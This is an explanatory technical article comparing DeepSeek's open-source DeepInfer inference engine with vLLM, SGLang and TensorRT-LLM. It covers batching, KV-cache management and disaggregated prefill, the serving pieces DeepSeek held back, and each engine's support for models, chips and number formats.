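# DeepSeek's DeepInfer compared with vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

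## What does an inference engine do, and who makes these four?

An inference engine is software that runs a trained AI model on chips to answer users' requests. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Inference uses those weights, without changing them, each time somebody uses the model. The engine largely determines how quickly an answer arrives and how many people one chip can serve at once, and therefore what an answer costs.

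DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that publishes the weights of its models. It serves those models to the public with its own engine, DeepInfer, which is derived from vLLM and which it released as open source on 20 October 2026. The other three engines had been in wide use for years by then. vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley. SGLang began with researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and other universities, several of whom had also worked on vLLM. The chipmaker Nvidia makes TensorRT-LLM for its own GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large models).

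### One request from prompt to answer

When a user sends a question to a language model, a server receives it, unpacks it and passes it to the engine, then packages the answer for the user's application (Red Hat, *vLLM vs. Ollama*). An engine can also work without a server. In this mode, called offline inference, a program passes the engine a prepared batch of prompts and collects the results. *Inside vLLM* (Gordić, 2025), a walk-through of vLLM's code, notes that the engine alone already reaches high throughput (tokens processed per second) but cannot serve customers over the web. Tokens are the units of text that language models read and write, usually a short word or part of one.

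The request joins a queue inside the engine. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced vLLM, which served requests in order of arrival so that none could wait forever. A scheduler groups several requests into a batch, which the chip processes together. A simple scheduler keeps the batch fixed until the longest answer is complete, so short requests wait for long ones. Modern engines regroup after every step, removing finished requests and adding waiting ones, so a new request waits only one step if there is memory for it. This is usually called continuous batching, though Nvidia calls it in-flight batching.

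The next stage is prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. An operation called attention then compares the query of token i with the keys of all tokens up to and including i, and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The result is oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the weight aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) and d is the number of entries in each vector. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, its keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the engine can store them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, instead of computing them again. Prefill fills this cache for the 500 tokens of the question and produces the first token of the answer.

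Decode produces the remaining tokens, normally one per step. At each step, the model computes the newest token's query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, and attends to everything in the cache to produce the next token. Decoding stops when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. Speculative decoding can speed this up by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the main model checks in one step.

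### Why arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode

Prefill and decode use the same weights but are limited by different parts of the chip. In prefill, all the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can read each weight from memory once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The arithmetic then takes longer than the reading. In decode, each step produces one new token per request and must finish before the next can start. For a single user, the chip reads every weight in the model and does only two operations with each, so the reading takes longer.

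Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on OPT-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 26 GB. The KV cache takes about 800 KB per token, because each of the model's 40 layers stores two vectors (key and value) of 5,120 numbers each, at two bytes per number. On an Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, about 12 GB remain for the cache. This example assumes, in round figures, that the GPU reads 2 terabytes per second from its memory and performs 300 trillion operations per second, and that each token requires 26 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

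Prefilling the 500-token question then takes 13 trillion operations, or 43 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 13 milliseconds. A decode step for one user also takes 13 milliseconds to read the weights but less than 0.1 milliseconds for arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Batching puts them to use, since one reading of the weights can serve every request in the batch. Each request still brings its own KV cache, which the chip must also read, and so the steps get longer. With 500 tokens in the cache of every request, the sums come out like this:

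| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.4 GB | 13.2 ms | 76 | 76 |
| 7 | 28.8 GB | 14.4 ms | 69 | 490 |
| 30 | 38 GB | 19 ms | 53 | 1,580 |

Going from one request to 30 multiplies throughput by about 21 and cuts interactivity, the tokens per second that one user receives, by about 30%. These figures are ceilings because they leave out scheduling, communication between chips and interruptions when new prompts arrive. Operators still have to balance throughput against interactivity. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a deployment recipe for DeepSeek's current model, advises raising the cap on simultaneous requests if a queue builds up and memory permits, and lowering it if large batches hurt response times.

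The table ends at 30 requests because they fill the 12 GB. Throughput depends as much on how many requests fit into memory as on how fast the chip reads it, and vLLM was originally built to fit more requests.

### vLLM and PagedAttention

In early 2023 an engine could have fitted only seven such requests on that GPU, not 30. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so engines reserved one contiguous block of memory per request for the longest possible sequence. For OPT that was 2,048 tokens, so each request took 1.6 GB of the 12 GB. Kwon and colleagues found that between 20.4% and 38.2% of the reserved cache memory held data for actual tokens in the systems they compared. The rest was space for tokens that had not been generated yet or never would be, and gaps between reservations.

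Their remedy, PagedAttention, borrows from the way operating systems manage memory. The engine divides the cache into small blocks of equal size and assigns any free block when a request needs one, so each request wastes less than one block. In the paper's example, each block holds four tokens and the prompt has seven, so the engine takes two free blocks, numbers 7 and 1 in the GPU's memory, and records their order in a block table. Prefill fills block 7 and three of the four slots in block 1, and the first decode step fills the last slot. The second step needs a new block, so the engine takes number 3 and adds it to the table. To compute attention, the GPU uses the table to find the blocks and fetches them one after another. The result is mathematically the same as if they were side by side in memory.

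The table also lets sequences share blocks, for example when a user asks for two answers to one prompt. A counter on each block records how many sequences use it. Before an answer writes to a shared block, the engine copies only that block. If memory runs out, vLLM suspends the requests that arrived last. It either moves their cache to the server's ordinary memory or discards it and rebuilds it later. Rebuilding is faster than one might expect, because a single prefill can process both the prompt and the part of the answer already written.

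Paging required the team to write its own GPU programs for attention, because standard ones expect contiguous memory. Larger blocks let the GPU read more in parallel but waste more memory. Kwon and colleagues report two to four times the throughput of FasterTransformer (an earlier Nvidia library) and Orca (a research system that had pioneered regrouping after every step) at the same latency, with larger gains for longer sequences and bigger models. In the table above, throughput rises a little over threefold when the number of requests goes from seven to 30, so tighter packing alone could plausibly account for a gain of that size.

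Researchers at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab released vLLM in June 2023. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*, from August 2026, contains 584 changes by 270 contributors, 76 of them new. The university has handed the project over, and the PyTorch Foundation, which also looks after the machine-learning library PyTorch, has hosted it since 2025. Ion Stoica, a co-author of the vLLM paper, and other researchers founded Inferact in January 2026 to build a business on the engine. The company raised $150 million at a valuation of $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). vLLM remains under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. SGLang and TensorRT-LLM use the same licence.

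### SGLang and RadixAttention

PagedAttention managed the cache of requests in progress. Once an answer was complete, the engine freed the blocks and lost their contents, so it often had to repeat work. A chatbot receives the entire conversation again with every new message, and a program that sends a thousand questions with the same instructions makes the engine process those instructions a thousand times. The original vLLM could keep a prefix (the opening part of a prompt) for reuse, but the operator had to define it beforehand.

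*Fast and Expressive LLM Inference with RadixAttention and SGLang* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presented an engine that finds such overlaps automatically. SGLang is short for Structured Generation Language, and half of the project was a language, a set of commands inside Python for programs that call a model many times. The commands could, for instance, copy a prompt into several parallel branches and merge the results. The other half was the engine, whose main novelty was RadixAttention.

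RadixAttention keeps the cache of finished requests, both prompts and answers, in a radix tree. Each path from the root represents a sequence of tokens, and sequences that begin the same way share the first part of their path. When a request arrives, the engine follows its tokens down the tree as far as they match, reuses the cache up to that point and runs prefill only on the rest. It can reuse the cache only for a shared beginning, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. The same sentence therefore has a different cache when the text before it is different.

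The 2023 paper *SGLang* gives an example. A first conversation, made up of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's greeting and the model's reply, enters the tree as one branch. The user's next message extends that branch. When a second user starts a conversation under the same system prompt, the engine splits the branch where the two texts diverge, so both conversations share the part before the split. When memory fills up, the engine removes the leaf that has gone unused for longest. It can remove shared text only after everything that branches from it is gone. A counter on each node prevents the engine from removing text that a running request still needs. Cached text and running requests use the same memory, so under heavy load the engine clears the entire cache to make room for a larger batch.

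How much this saves depends on the hit rate, the share of prompt tokens that the engine finds in the cache. The hit rate depends on the order in which the engine handles requests, because an engine that jumps between unrelated requests keeps evicting entries it will soon need. SGLang's scheduler therefore preferred the waiting request with the longest match in the cache. *SGLang: Efficient Execution of Structured Language Model Programs* proves that this order is optimal for a fixed set of requests and a cache at least as large as the longest of them. The engine finishes everything on one branch of the tree before starting the next, so it computes each shared stretch exactly once. However, a request with no match can wait indefinitely while better-matched ones keep arriving. vLLM avoids this by serving requests in order of arrival, while the SGLang paper leaves fairness to future work.

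Zheng and colleagues measured SGLang at up to 6.4 times the throughput of earlier systems, including vLLM. Their workloads were agents, long conversations, and questions with shared examples, where much of the cache can be reused, and vLLM at the time recomputed it for each request. vLLM has since added prefix caching, which the PyTorch Foundation lists among its features, so the 6.4 figure is out of date. A more lasting finding is that RadixAttention caused no noticeable slowdown even when nothing in the cache matched, so the researchers left it on permanently.

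Five people, including Stoica, signed both the vLLM and SGLang papers, and the SGLang team acknowledged reusing some of vLLM's code. SGLang is now hosted by LMSYS, a non-profit organization for open-source AI, and runs on more than 400,000 GPUs by the project's own count. Its creators and core maintainers have also founded a company, RadixArk, which has raised $100 million from investors including Nvidia's venture capital arm, according to its notice on Business Wire. In July 2026, LMSYS (2026) described joint work by RadixArk, Google and volunteers to run SGLang on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The radix cache is still one of SGLang's features.

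### TensorRT-LLM

Nvidia released TensorRT-LLM to the public on 19 October 2023, four months after vLLM's release. Its distinctive idea was to compile the model. The library also included continuous batching and paged attention, and Nvidia presented it as a way to make many known optimizations work together, since separate implementations often conflicted.

A GPU runs kernels, small programs for single operations such as a matrix multiplication. Between kernels, intermediate results normally travel to the GPU's memory and back, and each launch takes a little time. The first TensorRT-LLM took a description of the model as a graph of operations and passed it to Nvidia's TensorRT compiler. The compiler chose the fastest kernel for each operation on the GPU being used, fused neighbouring operations into single kernels where it could, and combined the result into one graph that the GPU could launch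 in one go. It could not produce some fusions itself. Developers had to insert FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention, by hand as a plug-in because it interleaves so many operations. The output was a file containing the weights and the execution plan.

Users of the early TensorRT-LLM had to build a model before running it, which vLLM did not require. Nvidia has since moved away from that design. The project's repository page, *TensorRT LLM* (Nvidia now drops the hyphen), describes a library built on PyTorch that developers can modify in ordinary PyTorch code. Nvidia has developed it publicly on GitHub since March 2025. The library still runs only on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia still designs both the hardware and the kernels.

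### V4.1-Flash and models that need many chips

DeepInfer runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (V4.1-Flash for short), an open-weight model that DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September 2026. Its main network is about forty times the size of OPT-13B. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives 552 billion parameters for this network and another 196 billion for lookup tables that hold information on short runs of tokens. Only 8 billion parameters are active for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Input tokens use fewer because most of them pass through only the first half of the model's layers.

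The rest of the saving comes from a mixture of experts (MoE), a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each layer of V4.1-Flash has 384 of them, and a router picks six for each token; one more expert processes every token. With 16 billion active parameters, generating an output token takes about 32 billion operations, not much more than in OPT-13B. All the experts must still be held in memory, because any token may need any of them. The weights take up 511 GB by vLLM's count, and vLLM fits them on one tray of four GB200 GPUs or one server with eight H200s.

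Batching is also less effective in an MoE. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert processes one token in 64. A batch of 64 decode tokens then uses nearly two thirds of the experts in each layer, most of them for just one or two tokens, so the chip reads all those weights to do very little computation. To reuse an expert's weights as often as a dense model would, the batch has to be about 64 times larger, which takes the cache memory of many chips.

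Expert parallelism (EP) makes this possible by spreading the experts over several chips. With EP64, which uses 64 chips, each chip holds six experts per layer of V4.1-Flash and applies them to tokens from the whole group. In every layer, the tokens have to travel across the network to their experts and back. Data parallelism (DP) gives different requests to different chips that hold the same weights. Engines often use DP for attention, so that each chip keeps the cache of its own requests, and EP for the experts. The main alternative is tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across the chips so that they all work on every token together.

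Prefill and decode also compete for the same GPUs. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026), which experiments with changes to V4.1-Flash, reports that the model in SGLang takes 18.8 microseconds per prompt token on a GB200 tray and 60.8 on an H200 node, excluding a fixed overhead and a term that grows with the square of the prompt's length. A new prompt of 50,000 tokens therefore occupies the tray for at least 0.94 seconds and the H200 node for about three. If the same GPUs are also generating answers for other users, those users see their text stall unless the engine splits the prompt into chunks and runs decode steps between them. Disaggregation removes the conflict by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, but the KV cache of every prompt must then be sent from one group to the other. Two papers, Splitwise and DistServe, developed the idea, and later research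 on serving, such as *RadixFlow* (2026), still cites both. For V4.1-Flash on GB300 GPUs, vLLM's recipe assigns one tray to prefill and four to decode.

This model needs little memory for its KV cache. DeepSeek puts the global part, which covers the whole context, at 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what its predecessor V4-Flash needed. At that rate the 50,000-token prompt takes 45 MB, compared with 41 GB at OPT-13B's rate. Each layer also keeps the keys and values of the latest 128 tokens, but that part does not grow with the text. The model accepts a context of up to 1,048,576 tokens, for which the global cache takes about 0.9 GB. OPT-13B would use that much memory for about 1,140 tokens.

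vLLM concludes that weights and batch size, and no longer the cache, set the limit on capacity, though it tells operators to measure before relying on that. The advice is sound, because 890 bytes is DeepSeek's figure and other engines may need more. On four H200s, vLLM reports 38.5 GiB of cache per GPU for about 20 million tokens, which works out at some 2,000 bytes per token. One likely reason is number format: DeepSeek's figure assumes four bits per number in the main cache, while vLLM's commands for Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, for example, set the cache to an eight-bit format.

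## What did DeepSeek release, and what did it hold back?

DeepSeek released the software that runs V4.1-Flash on one group of chips. It held back most of the software that joins many groups into a public service, but published descriptions of it. An outsider can run DeepSeek's engine on a prepared batch of prompts, but needs more than the published code to offer a chatbot or an API (application programming interface, which lets other programs send requests to a model).

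### From separate libraries to an engine

DeepSeek had been publishing pieces of its serving software for twenty months before DeepInfer appeared. In the week starting 24 February 2025, it released five code repositories, one a day (DeepSeek, *open infra index*, 2025). Three were GPU libraries. FlashMLA computes attention during decode for models that use DeepSeek's compressed KV cache. DeepEP sends tokens to experts on other chips and returns the results. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek also published 3FS, a file system that spreads data over many storage servers. It was already using 3FS to look up stored KV caches for its older models V3 and R1.

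vLLM and SGLang built these pieces into their own engines, but DeepSeek did not release the engine in which it had combined them. In April 2025 DeepSeek announced in *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine* that it would contribute this engine to the open-source community, but the full code did not follow. Riley (2026) recalls the company's reasons in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*. The engine was an early fork of vLLM, a copy that DeepSeek had since developed separately, and it had become tied to the company's internal tools for managing clusters. Maintaining a large open-source project was also too much work for what DeepSeek called "a small research team focused on developing better models". vLLM's Apache 2.0 licence allowed DeepSeek to keep its changes private.

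DeepInfer came out eighteen months later, on 20 October 2026. Riley covered the release that day, though a later article from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, implies 28 October.

The narrow scope of the release probably eases the staffing problem. DeepInfer runs one model on two types of chip, so a small team has far less to maintain than the vLLM project with its hundreds of contributors. DeepInfer is still tied to DeepSeek's internal systems, which the company gives as the reason some parts are missing. Its announcement nevertheless overstated how much of the inference framework was released. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) quotes the company on its "fully open-sourced models, operator libraries, and inference frameworks".

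### What the code contains

According to Park's article *DeepInfer* (2026), written for the Korean community of PyTorch users, DeepInfer has two layers. The lower layer consists of DeepSeek's kernel libraries, which have their own repositories that the DeepInfer repository links to. The upper layer is the engine, which schedules requests, uses data parallelism for attention and expert parallelism for the experts, and does speculative decoding with a system called DSpark. The engine can also force an answer into a prescribed format, and it has a batch-invariant mode, in which a prompt's result does not depend on the other requests in its batch. DeepSeek chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which vLLM also uses.

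The engine supports Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, an update DeepSeek had released the weekend before, as the supported model. The company plans to add performance improvements and code for its future models to the same repository.

Users run the engine through a Python class called `LLM`, which offers only offline inference. The file `llm.py`, the only one in the entry points directory, provides this class. Offline inference suits jobs where all the prompts exist beforehand, such as scoring a model on a test set or labelling a million documents.

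### deepseek-recipe

Together with the engine, DeepSeek released deepseek-recipe, which translates between API requests and tokens. An application sends a structured request containing messages, the role of each speaker, descriptions of the available tools, and settings. The model accepts only a single sequence of tokens, with special markers separating the parts. deepseek-recipe converts the request into that sequence, which must exactly match the format the model was trained on, and then converts the output tokens back into a structured reply.

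deepseek-recipe handles the three common request formats, Chat Completions, Responses and Messages, according to 卜, in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It finds the special markers first, which lets it cut the ordinary text into segments and convert them in parallel. This saves time on long prompts. It also interprets the output while the model is still writing.

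Small differences in this translation can change how a model behaves without causing a visible error. vLLM's deployment recipe, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, warns of one such difference, in reasoning effort. DeepSeek's API has three levels, low, high and max, and converts them to 50, 75 and 100. The open-source prompt encoder, which vLLM follows, has four levels, low, high, xhigh and max, and converts them to 25, 50, 75 and 100. The number then goes into the prompt as a short text before the first message. An application tuned at "high" on DeepSeek's API therefore drops from an effort of 75 to 50 when it moves to a vLLM server. Passing the number itself to vLLM avoids this.

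The recipe describes another problem. By default, the model reasons at an effort of 50. If the limit on output tokens is low, it can use all of them on reasoning and return an empty answer, which makes the model look broken. According to Global Times, deepseek-recipe uses the same logic as the official API, so that other companies' deployments behave as DeepSeek's does. That would remove discrepancies like the one in the effort levels. Since deepseek-recipe is a separate component, operators of other engines can in principle use it too.

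### No server for live requests

The repository's only HTTP interface is for profiling the engine's performance and is off by default, as Park notes. It does not accept prompts. A live service needs a program that takes requests at any time, checks who sent them, passes the prompts to the engine, streams each token to the user as it appears and cancels the work if the user leaves.

To get the full benefit of continuous batching, a server has to pass new requests to the scheduler between steps. A simple web server that called the `LLM` class once for each group of waiting requests would lose much of that benefit. 雷峰网 describes a scheduler that already handles requests joining, finishing or losing their place between steps, so an operator would be adding a front end to it. With deepseek-recipe available for the translation, this is probably the easiest gap to close.

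### The cache store

The KV cache system is a much larger omission. Chatbots and agents (models that work through a task by calling tools) receive their whole history again at every turn. GPU memory is too small to hold the caches for all these histories for long, so DeepSeek stores them elsewhere and loads them when the conversation resumes.

DeepSeek treats the two parts of V4.1-Flash's cache differently. 卜 reports the arrangement in DeepSeek's own service:

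| | Block cache | Window cache |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | the whole context | the latest 128 tokens |
| Location | 3FS, about 100 PiB | the machines' own memory |
| Kept for | 3 days for agents, 7 days for chatbots | about 180 seconds |
| If it is missing | prefill has to process the text again | the engine recomputes the latest 128 tokens |

At DeepSeek's figure of 890 bytes per token, the 100-pebibyte store (about 113 million gigabytes) holds about 126 trillion tokens. DeepSeek says that one cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day. If all of them were new, the store would fill up in less than 20 hours, but it keeps its contents for at least three days. It can therefore take in at most 42 trillion new tokens a day, or 27% of the traffic. The remaining 73% or more must be text that the system has processed before, or text whose cache it does not store. This estimate assumes that the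 store holds one copy of everything and serves one cluster. More copies or clusters would lower the 27% limit.

The store's bandwidth also suggests heavy reuse. DeepSeek reports a peak of 10 TiB per second for reading and about 850 GiB per second for writing, a ratio of twelve to one. If typical traffic has a similar ratio, the service reads each piece of cache about a dozen times on average before deleting it. An operator without such a store has to rerun prefill on any of this text that is no longer in the chips' or servers' own memory.

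The window cache does not need permanent storage because it is useful mainly while a session is active. Its hit rate is above 98%, even though DeepSeek retains the data only briefly. A miss requires little computation, since the engine recomputes just 128 tokens and lets them attend only to one another in that window.

An operator could build something similar starting from 3FS, which is public. In its 2025 index, DeepSeek reports 6.6 TiB per second from a cluster of 180 storage nodes. At the same speed per node, 10 TiB per second would take about 270 nodes. The operator would also have to write the software between the file system and the engine. That software must label each stretch of cache so that a later prompt can find it, decide what to delete, and load the data into GPU memory before the GPUs need it.

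Alibaba Cloud built its own KV cache store on 3FS and reports that its engineers raised the number of random four-kilobyte reads per second by 150% by spreading network traffic more evenly and tuning the handling of small reads. They also had to add management tools for the cloud. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but a gain of that size suggests that 3FS was far from optimal for this use when they began.

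### Joining prefill to decode

Besides prefill and decode, DeepSeek runs a third stage, a vision encoder that turns images into vectors the model can read, on a separate group of chips. Riley reports that, according to the project's README, the engine already has most of the functions needed for this. The published code lacks the components that connect the groups.

In a live service, some program has to choose a prefill machine for each request and a decode machine with enough free memory. It then has to start the transfer of the KV cache from one to the other, and find a replacement if either machine fails. V4.1-Flash's cache is so small that the transfer moves little data, and most of the operator's effort would go into the coordination.

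The sizes of the prefill and decode groups also need to suit the traffic. Summarizing long documents puts more load on prefill, while answering short questions that require long reasoning puts more on decode. DeepSeek uses ordinary eight-chip servers for prefill and "supernodes", in which fast links connect 64 to 128 chips, for decode. An automatic system adjusts the ratio of prefill to decode as traffic changes, 卜 reports. An operator could begin with a fixed ratio and accept that one group will sometimes sit idle while requests queue for the other. Even a fixed ratio requires a large installation, since the smallest deployment DeepSeek describes as efficient has 64 GPUs for each stage.

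### Distributing requests among replicas

The fourth omission is the software that distributes requests among data-parallel replicas. It is easy to confuse with expert load balancing, which the release includes. Expert load balancing addresses the problem of the model's router sending too many tokens to a few popular experts. Balancing between replicas happens earlier, when the service chooses a replica for each request.

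This decision affects every replica in a large expert-parallel group. The chips exchange tokens in every layer, so none can finish a step before the slowest one does. Suppose that 63 of 64 replicas need 20 milliseconds for a step, but the last needs 30 because it has received several very long conversations. All 64 then take 30 milliseconds, and the group loses a third of its throughput.

Sending each request to the least busy replica would avoid this but can waste cached work. If the engines keep their caches only locally, moving a conversation to another replica means running prefill on its history again. With DeepSeek's shared store, the new replica can load the block cache from 3FS and recompute just the last 128 tokens, which is much less work. The cache system therefore lets the load balancer move requests more freely, and an operator who builds only one of the two will benefit less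 from it.

According to Riley, DeepSeek explains both systems in a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. 卜 gives no rule for assigning requests to replicas, but the high hit rate of the window cache is one clue to the balancing. The cache is in the machines' own memory, so follow-up messages must usually return to a machine that has the cached data, unless the machines can read one another's memory.

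### What the other engines supply for live service

vLLM includes a server that accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API. Park gives 0.31.0 as the minimum version for V4.1-Flash, and vLLM's recipe covers separate prefill and decode groups as well as single machines. SGLang also has its own server and code for this model. When the preceding generation, DeepSeek-V4, appeared in April 2026, LMSYS announced support on the same day, with a prefix cache called ShadowRadix and a feature called HiSparse, which extends the KV cache into the memory of the server's main processor. TensorRT-LLM has a server command, `trtllm-serve`, and can also run prefill and decode on different GPUs.

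Other software can take over the distribution of requests. Nvidia's Dynamo, a layer above the engines, takes existing caches into account when it chooses where to send a request. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a guide to serving V4.1-Flash's predecessor, combines Dynamo with vLLM, even though Nvidia has its own engine, TensorRT-LLM. The guide gives commands for B200 and H200 GPUs, with or without separating prefill from decode. An operator of DeepInfer would have to write either an equivalent of Dynamo or an adapter for a similar system.

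No engine comes with 100 PiB of storage, so users of vLLM and SGLang cannot simply reproduce DeepSeek's service either, but they can connect a cache store that somebody else has built. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Alibaba Cloud sells as a separate service and that connects to vLLM or SGLang through a small library. PolarKV uses memory for speed and cloud storage for capacity. It divides both into portions and puts each portion of memory on the same virtual machine as its matching portion of storage, so most of the traffic between the two stays off the network. The team reports that, in tests of the company's own product, PolarKV shortened the wait for the first token by up to 80%. The saving depends on how much of the text in a customer's requests repeats.

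### What DeepInfer owes to the other engines

Park reports that, according to DeepSeek, DeepInfer was originally built mainly on vLLM and also took ideas from SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. The connection with vLLM is still visible in the code. Like DeepInfer, vLLM has an `LLM` class for offline inference, in `entrypoints/llm.py`. The central class in both projects is `LLMEngine`, and some of the names that 雷峰网 lists for DeepInfer's internal data, such as `SchedulerOutputs` and `SamplerOutput`, also occur in early versions of vLLM.

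SGLang's influence is clearest in the scheduler. DeepInfer's Zero-Overhead Batch Scheduler prepares the next batch while the GPU is still working on the current one. SGLang had introduced a scheduler with the same name and purpose in version 0.4, in December 2024. The shared name is consistent with DeepSeek's acknowledgement, but it does not prove that the company copied any code.

Because DeepInfer began as an early fork of vLLM, it does not automatically receive vLLM's later improvements. DeepSeek's engineers have to port each one they want or write their own version. vLLM's developers face the same work if they want DeepInfer's improvements, and the licence now allows them to use its code in addition to the libraries they had already adopted.

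## Which models, chips and features does each engine support?

DeepInfer supports by far the narrowest range of models and chips of the four engines. It runs only V4.1-Flash, by default the version of 17 October 2026, and only on Nvidia's SM100 GPUs (the Blackwell data-centre generation, such as the B200) and Huawei's Ascend 950. vLLM and SGLang also run V4.1-Flash on other chips, and they support dozens of other models. TensorRT-LLM runs many models too, but only on Nvidia's chips, and no Nvidia document found so far lists V4.1-Flash as a supported model.

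The table shows what each engine supported in October and November 2026, except that the TensorRT-LLM column goes only to August, the date of Nvidia's release notes for version 1.3.0rc24. Number formats are ways of storing a model's weights in fewer bits.

| | DeepInfer | vLLM | SGLang | TensorRT-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4.1-Flash | yes | since version 0.30.0 | preview image only | no evidence found |
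| Other model families | none | DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GLM, Kimi, GPT-OSS and many more | much the same, plus some image and speech generators | DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GLM, Kimi, GPT-OSS, Nemotron and others |
| Chips for V4.1-Flash | Nvidia SM100, Ascend 950 | Nvidia H200, B200, B300, GB200, GB300; AMD MI300X to MI355X | Nvidia GB300, AMD MI355X | – |
| Chips for other models | – | also older Nvidia and AMD, Intel, Ascend (plug-in) | also older Nvidia, Ascend A2 and A3, Google TPU | Nvidia only, from the A100 on |
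| Number formats | the model's own (MXFP4, MXFP8) | MXFP4, MXFP8, NVFP4, FP8 and others | MXFP4, MXFP8, NVFP4, FP8 and others | FP8, NVFP4, MXFP4, INT4 |
| API server | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Structured output | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reproducible output | yes, on Nvidia only | beta, not tested with V4.1-Flash | yes, but not for V4.1-Flash | no batch-invariant mode found |

### Versions and models

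vLLM's deployment recipe, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, recommends version 0.31.0, which fixes a problem with moving the KV cache out of GPU memory. Like DeepInfer, it defaults to the 17 October version of the model. Only the weights have changed since the September version, so the same command serves both. The developers checked the listed chips with the September weights and have not rechecked them, but the results very probably carry over because the model's size and structure are the same.

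DeepSeek reports that the update raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3 and made its answers shorter. Shorter answers take less compute to generate, so a comparison of two engines on this model should use the same version of it for both.

SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists V4.1-Flash under 10 September, one day after the weights were released, according to vLLM's recipe. However, no regular SGLang release includes the model yet, so the standard installation through Python's package manager cannot serve it. Users have to download a preview container image, which holds the engine and everything it depends on. The project added Ling-3.1-flash in October and ERNIE-5.5-Flash in November, from two other Chinese developers.

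TensorRT-LLM does run the preceding generation, DeepSeek-V4. Nvidia improved its support in May 2026 with new attention kernels, and in July let it load V4 weights in a mixture of formats. Nvidia also warned in July that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, can hang on GB300 GPUs when prefill and decode run separately. In August, Nvidia listed a fault in which V4-Flash sometimes reports a failure while shutting down, after finishing its work correctly.

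V4.1-Flash came out a month after those notes. The existing V4 code probably couldn't run it unchanged, since vLLM's developers list six differences between the two designs, including the lookup tables and the way input tokens skip half of the layers. A later version of TensorRT-LLM may have added support for the model.

### Which engine Nvidia uses for DeepSeek's models

Nvidia publishes ready-made configurations for Dynamo, its software for distributing requests, each for a particular engine. In July 2026, Nvidia's *LLM Inference Quick Start Recipes* had configurations for running DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, on vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a configuration only for TensorRT-LLM, and Nvidia's *DeepSeek V3.2 NVFP4* says it uses 32 GB200 GPUs. V4-Flash and V4-Pro had configurations for vLLM and SGLang but not TensorRT-LLM.

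For V4, Nvidia's *Model Early Access Builds* also lists containers with vLLM and SGLang for B200 and GB200 GPUs, but none with TensorRT-LLM. In its vLLM-based guide to V4-Flash, Nvidia calls the SGLang variants experimental. For V4.1-Flash, vLLM's developers give their own instructions for Dynamo, which they tested on B300 GPUs with the September weights. SGLang's recipe lists Dynamo as one of two ways to distribute requests.

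Nvidia does not reserve DeepSeek's newest models for its own engine. A plausible reason is that vLLM and SGLang usually support a new model within days, while tuning TensorRT-LLM takes longer. According to Nvidia's *Which inference tools support deploying DeepSeek-R1 in a self-hosted environment*, its packaged version of R1 uses TensorRT-LLM on GPU combinations for which Nvidia has optimized it and falls back on vLLM elsewhere, which fits this explanation.

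The same difference appears with models other than DeepSeek's. Of the 28 entries in Nvidia's July list of guides for running an engine without Dynamo, 21 have a guide for vLLM, 19 for SGLang and 14 for TensorRT-LLM. The list understates what the engines can do, since it has no TensorRT-LLM guide for V4, but it gives a rough idea of where users will find help.

### Number formats and chips

Whether a chip can run V4.1-Flash depends mainly on its memory and the number formats it can compute with. DeepSeek stores the experts' weights in MXFP4, which encodes each weight in four bits as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Each block of 32 weights also shares an eight-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies every value in the block. With a scale of 1/64, for example, the code for 3 means 3/64. Including the scale, each weight takes 4.25 bits. The experts' weights occupy 260 GiB without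 the scales, by vLLM's count, and would take about 1,040 GiB at 16 bits each.

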